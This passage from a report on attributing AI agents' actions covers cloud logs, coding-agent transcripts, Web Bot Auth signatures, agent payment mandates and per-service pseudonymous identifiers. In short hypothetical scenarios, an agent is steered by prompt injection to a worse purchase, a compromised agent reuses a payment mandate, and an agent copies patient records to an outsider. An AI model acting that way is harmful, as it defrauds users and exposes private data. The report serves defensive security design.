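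An AWS client signs each request with a secret key that comes with its temporary credentials. Someone who has seen only a request can't make new ones, but a thief who copies the credentials can sign requests from another machine, because the credentials aren't tied to one. The extra names would appear on the thief's requests too. If the forecast were a file in S3, the AWS storage service, CloudTrail would record its deletion only if the account's owner had turned on logging for individual files.

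AWS also hosts agents in a service called Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which gives each deployed agent a workload identity. An agent there normally calls other AWS services through a role assigned to the deployment. Two sessions of one agent can share that role, so the role's name alone does not distinguish them.

### Coding agents on a developer's machine

Suppose Alice is a developer and the two sessions are copies of Claude Code on her laptop. They run commands under her operating-system account and use the credentials already saved there. The shared drive receives her credential from her laptop, so it logs their actions under her name. Security Risk Advisors' *The AI Attribution Problem Nobody in Security Is Talking About* (2026) describes the same problem on Windows, where an agent has the user's security identifier and often works through the user's ordinary programs. The consultancy expects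 some employees to exploit this by blaming the AI for things they did themselves.

Most companies already have software that records which programs run on their laptops. Security Risk Advisors proposes using these records to score how likely it is that an agent was responsible:

- 90 to 100 if the agent's own process performed the action
- 80 to 100 if an AI process connected directly to an AI company or to Microsoft 365
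- 50 to 79 if another program, such as Word, acted on a file that the agent had recently read
- 30 to 49 if the signs are too weak for a confident answer
- below 30 for background activity.

The consultancy does not report how often these scores are right. The approach could work for Alice's sessions if each has its own process and one of them deleted the forecast file directly. If both sessions had read the file and another program deleted it a minute later, the records would link both sessions equally to the deletion.

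The session numbers that coding agents leave in environment variables would show which session deleted the forecast, but the shared drive receives them only if a program includes them in the request. Vendor logs can supply some of the missing information. The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic began providing companies with transcripts of local Claude Code sessions through its Compliance API in August 2026. An investigator could search the two sessions' transcripts for a command that deleted the forecast at 14:32.

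According to The Hacker News, the transcripts do not cover local configurations, activity with other companies' models, or hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at certain points in a session. If a hook deleted the file, the deletion might not appear in either transcript. Security Risk Advisors adds that a vendor's logs come from the same product they describe. This is a serious weakness if Alice says the product malfunctioned. It matters less if the question is whether Alice or the agent typed the command, because Anthropic has little reason to favour either answer.

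### How common the weaker methods are

Local agents may be the most common type. The Hacker News reports that they make up 68.6% of the agents Token Security finds at its customers. Token Security sells software for finding and governing AI agents, so its customers may not be typical. The article carries the company's marketing links and gives no sample size for this figure.

Token Security also commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, to survey 418 IT and security professionals. Of these, 68% rated their visibility into AI agents as high, but 82% had discovered an agent in the past year that was unknown to their security, IT or governance teams. If everyone answered both questions, at least half gave both answers. This suggests that many companies overestimate their visibility, and a company cannot look up a session in the logs of an agent it does not know it has.

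In the survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, which is still the best available figure for shared credentials. Neither survey measures how many agents use sender-constrained tokens, but default settings are a rough guide because many developers keep them. Google binds its tokens by default, while MCP uses bearer tokens and Entra appears to as well.

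### Results for Alice's two copies

| System | Most precise name it normally records | Where the name appears | Sender-constrained token | Does the log separate the two copies? | On whose word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP over HTTP | User and product | The token and `clientInfo` | No | Only with separate tokens or logged trace numbers | The agent platform's |
| MCP, local server | Owner of the key | The service's own account field | Usually not | No, if they share a key | Nobody vouches for the copy |
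| A2A | Depends on the scheme | Depends on the receiving agent | Only if the receiving agent requires it | Separates the tasks, but may not name the senders | The receiving agent's for the task, the vendor's for the copy |
| Entra, shared agent identity | Agent identity and user | `AgentId` and `UserId` in the Exchange log, `AppId` in the sign-in log | Apparently not | Only if each copy has its own token | Microsoft's for the token, the vendor's for the copy |
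| Entra, temporary identity for each session | The session's agent identity | The same fields | Apparently not | Yes | The software that holds the blueprint's credentials |
| Google Cloud | Deployed agent and user | Google's guides do not name the field | Yes, by default for Google's own services | No | Google's for the deployment |
| AWS with added session claims | User, agent and session | `onBehalfOf` and `transactionContext` in CloudTrail | No | Yes | The company's login server and whatever informed it |
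| Local coding agent, service log only | The developer | The service's own account field | Depends on the developer's credential | No | Nobody vouches for the copy |
| Local coding agent with vendor transcripts | The session | The vendor's transcript, not the service's log | Depends on the developer's credential | Usually, if the deletion appears in a transcript | The vendor's, and the harness on the laptop |

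## Agents that deal with other organisations, and the privacy of their users

Alice's company can set up its shared drive to recognise its agents, because one administrator controls both. But when an agent calls a service in another organisation, that organisation has to decide whose statements about the agent to trust.

*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) describes two steps for a service dealing with an organisation for the first time. The service has to get the organisation's public keys, then establish that they belong to the organisation they appear to belong to. Software can handle the first step, for instance by fetching the keys from a web address. The second step requires somebody to connect the keys to a real organisation, and Reece writes that no mechanism removes this need. The service only has to do this once for each organisation,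 since the organisation can use its old keys to vouch for new ones.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth, an IETF proposal, mainly addresses the first step. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, designed it for agents and websites with no existing relationship. It applies HTTP Message Signatures like this:

1. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a fixed address on its own website.
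2. The agent signs its request and names the operator's website in a header called `Signature-Agent`.
3. The site it is visiting fetches the operator's keys, unless it has a saved copy.
4. The site checks the signature. It can then log, limit or block requests by the operator's address.

A request to a letting agency might look like this:

```
GET /viewings HTTP/1.1
Host: lettings.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://assistant.example"
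Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1773066720;expires=1773067020;
    keyid="ba3e64==";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:(signature):
```

The only name here is that of the operator, `assistant.example`. In August 2025, Willison recorded a real request of this kind from ChatGPT's agent. Its `Signature-Agent` header contained `https://chatgpt.com`, while its user-agent string described an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. The signature let the site distinguish the agent from a person using Chrome, but did not name the user or the session.

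According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature shows that someone with a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the message. It does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon its address and set up another.

The example signature covers only the site's host name and the `Signature-Agent` header, which is the minimum. Anyone who obtains a copy can attach it to a different request to the same site, with any path and body, until it expires. The example signature lasts five minutes, but the draft recommends only a 24-hour maximum. It also advises, but does not require, agents to sign the method and path.

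The draft also has no way to revoke a key. An operator whose key is stolen can remove it from the published list, but sites may keep accepting it until their saved copies of the list expire, which takes up to a day with the settings in one of the draft's examples.

An operator could use Web Bot Auth to distinguish its agent instances by giving each one its own key, so that each would have a different `keyid` in the site's log. But a vendor with 5,000 open sessions would need to publish 5,000 keys, and Meunier and Major advise sites to limit how many keys they accept from one list. They also advise against long-lived, globally unique key identifiers, and warn that a key tied to one person lets sites track that person. The coarse name is therefore partly deliberate, although one of their examples has an agent sign as `https://agent.alice.example`.

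### What a payment credential adds

A merchant also needs to know whether the customer agreed to the purchase and will pay. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, Visa vets agents and gives each approved agent a signing key, according to VentureBeat. The merchant checks the agent's signature, and the protocol also provides for signatures that help the merchant recognise the customer and take payment. The merchant can rely on vetting by Visa, a company it already deals with, instead of investigating every operator itself. But "agent" here seems to mean an approved product, so the signature would not necessarily distinguish one running copy from another.

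Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) connects the customer's approval to a particular purchase. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, Alice could ask her agent to buy a flight for under $400 while she sleeps:

1. Alice approves two signed documents, called open mandates, on a screen that no language model controls. One limits what the agent may buy and the other limits the payment. Both contain the agent's public key.
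2. The airline sends the agent a signed description of the purchase, for instance a seat on a certain flight for $380.
3. The agent's software signs two closed mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. Each refers to the airline's document by its hash.
4. The airline checks the purchase against Alice's limits. The company that supplies the payment credential does the same for the payment.
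5. The airline and its payment processor return signed receipts.

If Alice disputes the charge, an investigator can recompute the hashes and see what she allowed, what the airline offered and what the agent accepted, none of which a DPoP proof shows. But the documents do not show why the agent chose that flight, so they would not reveal a prompt injection that had steered it to a worse flight at $399.

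Some of the evidence also depends on the agent's provider. AP2 allows a provider on a trusted list to sign the mandates in the user's place, and the evidence that Alice approved is then the provider's statement that she did. The agent's key identifies one instance only if the platform gives each instance its own key. AP2 leaves delegation from one shopping agent to another to future work.

Under AP2, an agent must not use an open mandate for another purchase unless it has received a rejection for the previous one. AP2 relies on the agent to obey this rule, even though it treats the agent as a potential attacker. A compromised agent could send the same mandate to two airlines, and the company that supplies the payment credential would probably be in the best position to notice.

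### Deployment in late 2026

Web Bot Auth became an official working-group draft on 1 September, according to the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Meta's personal agent, Muse, began signing some requests around 12 October. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Meta made no announcement and that few of the requests were signed by the end of the month.

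It is hard to say how much agent traffic these signatures could eventually cover. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) puts automated traffic at 57.4% of requests, but Search Engine Journal notes that Cloudflare's category for such traffic includes search crawlers and security scanners. In payments, Fortune (2026) reported in August that Visa and Mastercard were rapidly adapting their systems for shopping agents. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) said the same month that agents were starting to pay on their own, though only in marginal cases.

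Many agents will not identify themselves. Loosemore warns that an agent working in the customer's browser may look exactly like the customer. He recommends that services check signatures where they exist. He also recommends safeguards on risky actions, whoever takes them: spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the customer, receipts and a way to undo mistakes. These safeguards would protect a service even when its log does not show whether Alice or her agent acted.

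Sites that recognise an agent often want to know more about its user. Cloudflare observes that a site that blocks an entire agent platform because of one abuser also blocks people who only want to order a pizza. Companies that offer free trials have trouble when one person can start dozens of agents. In November 2026, Cloudflare introduced a joint effort to identify and manage such traffic in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)*. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, says a new coalition will take the work to standards bodies but has not named its members.

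Cloudflare's guiding principle is that a site should be able to recognise a user behind an agent, and hold them accountable, as if they had visited directly. Someone who reads a website without logging in usually does not give their name, so by the same comparison an agent doing that reading should not have to reveal more.

### How an identifier links a person's activities

Flanagan worries that the information agents send to earn trust will let services connect what one person does in different parts of life. She sees this as another reason to ask only for proof of authority when a service does not need an identity. She adds that an agent's requests may reveal more than browsing does, because they can include the person's goals and constraints. Her example is a request for a flight that suits a medical condition, fits a budget and gets the traveller to a job interview without their employer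 finding out.

Suppose Alice has a personal agent that looks for a flat and for treatment for an illness, and sends the same identifier, `agent-4471`, everywhere:

| What the agent does | What the service needs to know |
|---|---|
| Reads flat listings | Nothing about Alice, though it may want to limit requests |
| Books a viewing | That somebody will come, and how to reach them |
| Applies for a tenancy | Alice's name and income |
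| Reads a clinic's treatment pages | Nothing about Alice |
| Books an appointment | Alice's name and medical details |

The letting agency learns Alice's name from the tenancy application. If the clinic's website shares its visitor records with an advertising company, and the letting agency buys data from the same company, the agency can look up the shared identifier, `agent-4471`, and discover which treatments Alice has read about, even though she never gave the clinic's website her name.

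Flanagan's argument therefore works well for the two kinds of reading and probably for the viewing. It does not work for the tenancy application or the appointment, where the service needs to know who Alice is. Once both organisations have her name, they could match their records without an agent identifier.

The longer an identifier lasts, the more of a user's activity it can link. A name for a ten-minute session can link only what happens in those ten minutes, but a personal agent may run for months. The OAuth tokens in the 14:32 incident would be worse for Alice's privacy than `agent-4471` because their `sub` claim contains her email address. Hiding the instance's name would achieve little if every service still received her email address.

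Some new products make it easier to link an agent's activity across services. Verdict reports that Cloudflare is giving every account a permanent web address, which the account's owner can extend to particular agents. This helps a service find someone accountable, but an agent that used the address everywhere would leave the same name in every log. PC Gamer's *'Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot'* quotes Cloudflare's warning that, without a private alternative, sites would start to demand an account or a stable identifier before showing their content.

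### A different identifier for each service

A platform could instead give an agent instance a different identifier at each service, and reveal what an identifier stands for only when someone investigates an incident. It might compute the identifiers like this:

```
identifier = SHA-256(instance name, service name, random number)
```

The platform would choose a new, long random number for each combination of instance and service, and keep it secret. The letting agency might see `a91f...` and the clinic `3c07...`, and they could not tell from these numbers that both belonged to Alice's agent. Each service could still group the agent's requests in its own log, limit them or block them.

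If `3c07...` misused the clinic's booking system, the clinic would send the platform the identifier and the relevant log entries. The platform would reply with the instance's name and the random number, and the clinic could recompute the hash to confirm that it matched. The platform could not substitute an innocent instance later, because finding another name and number with the same hash is impractical if the hash function is sound. As with signed instance names, though, the platform could have chosen a misleading name from the start.

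The agent would also need a different key for each service, or the key's fingerprint would link its requests. The IETF's HTTP working group has considered a draft that would help. It includes an option for pseudonymous keys sent with the request itself, according to a February message by Pauly (2026).

Cloudflare already offers something similar for user accounts. It hashes usernames separately for each domain to make Hashed User IDs, which let a site act against one account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent. But these IDs identify the account, not the instance, so two of Alice's agents logged in to the same account would have the same ID.

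Anonymous credentials, which Cloudflare also proposes, can protect privacy further by letting a user prove that they are entitled to something without revealing which user they are. In the strictest designs even the issuer cannot trace a request, so after an incident the clinic would have nobody to ask who made the request.

### What this costs an investigation

Alice would have to trust the platform with the connection between her search for a flat and her search for treatment. A platform that hosts her agent probably already has that information. If the agent runs on her own computer, the list of services it has visited would be a new record that thieves could steal or a court could demand. But services would contact the platform only about incidents. This avoids a privacy problem that Reece describes, in which services contact the agent's home organisation at every request and so tell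 it which services the agent is using.

The clinic would have to trust the platform as well. A platform whose own agent caused the harm might answer slowly, refuse, or say it had deleted the records. The clinic could require a deadline for answers and a minimum storage period for records in a contract, but it may have no contract with the platform behind an agent that contacts it unannounced.

The clinic can block `3c07...` immediately, while it waits for the platform to answer. But the block doesn't apply at other services, where an agent that sends ten requests a second could make 36,000 for every hour the platform takes to respond. A user could also return to the clinic with a new instance and a new identifier. To prevent that, the platform could add a second identifier for the user that stays the same at the clinic but differs everywhere else. The clinic could then also refuse the same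 user a second free trial, provided the platform noticed when one person opened several accounts.

Investigations that span several services would be hampered most. Suppose an agent copies patient records from the clinic, stores them with a file-hosting company and emails a link to an outsider. The three services' logs contain three unrelated identifiers, and investigators cannot match them without the platform's help. If the agent had passed parts of the job to agents on two other platforms, investigators might need each platform's reply to learn which one to ask next. At two days per reply, tracing the job through all three platforms would take six days.

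Like Kühlewind and Birkholz, Reece wants each organisation to keep tamper-evident records that investigators can combine. The IETF turned down the AUDIT proposal for linked agent records for its July meeting then, according to Flanagan, gave it a session in San Francisco in November. But a trace number shared by every service would link Alice's activities just as `agent-4471` did, so such records would need the same protection as the identifiers.

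Separate identifiers can also hide an attack spread across many services. An agent that tried one stolen password at each of 100 clinics would look like 100 unrelated visitors, and only its platform could easily see the pattern. If two clinics became suspicious, the platform could confirm that their identifiers belong to the same instance without telling either clinic who the user is.
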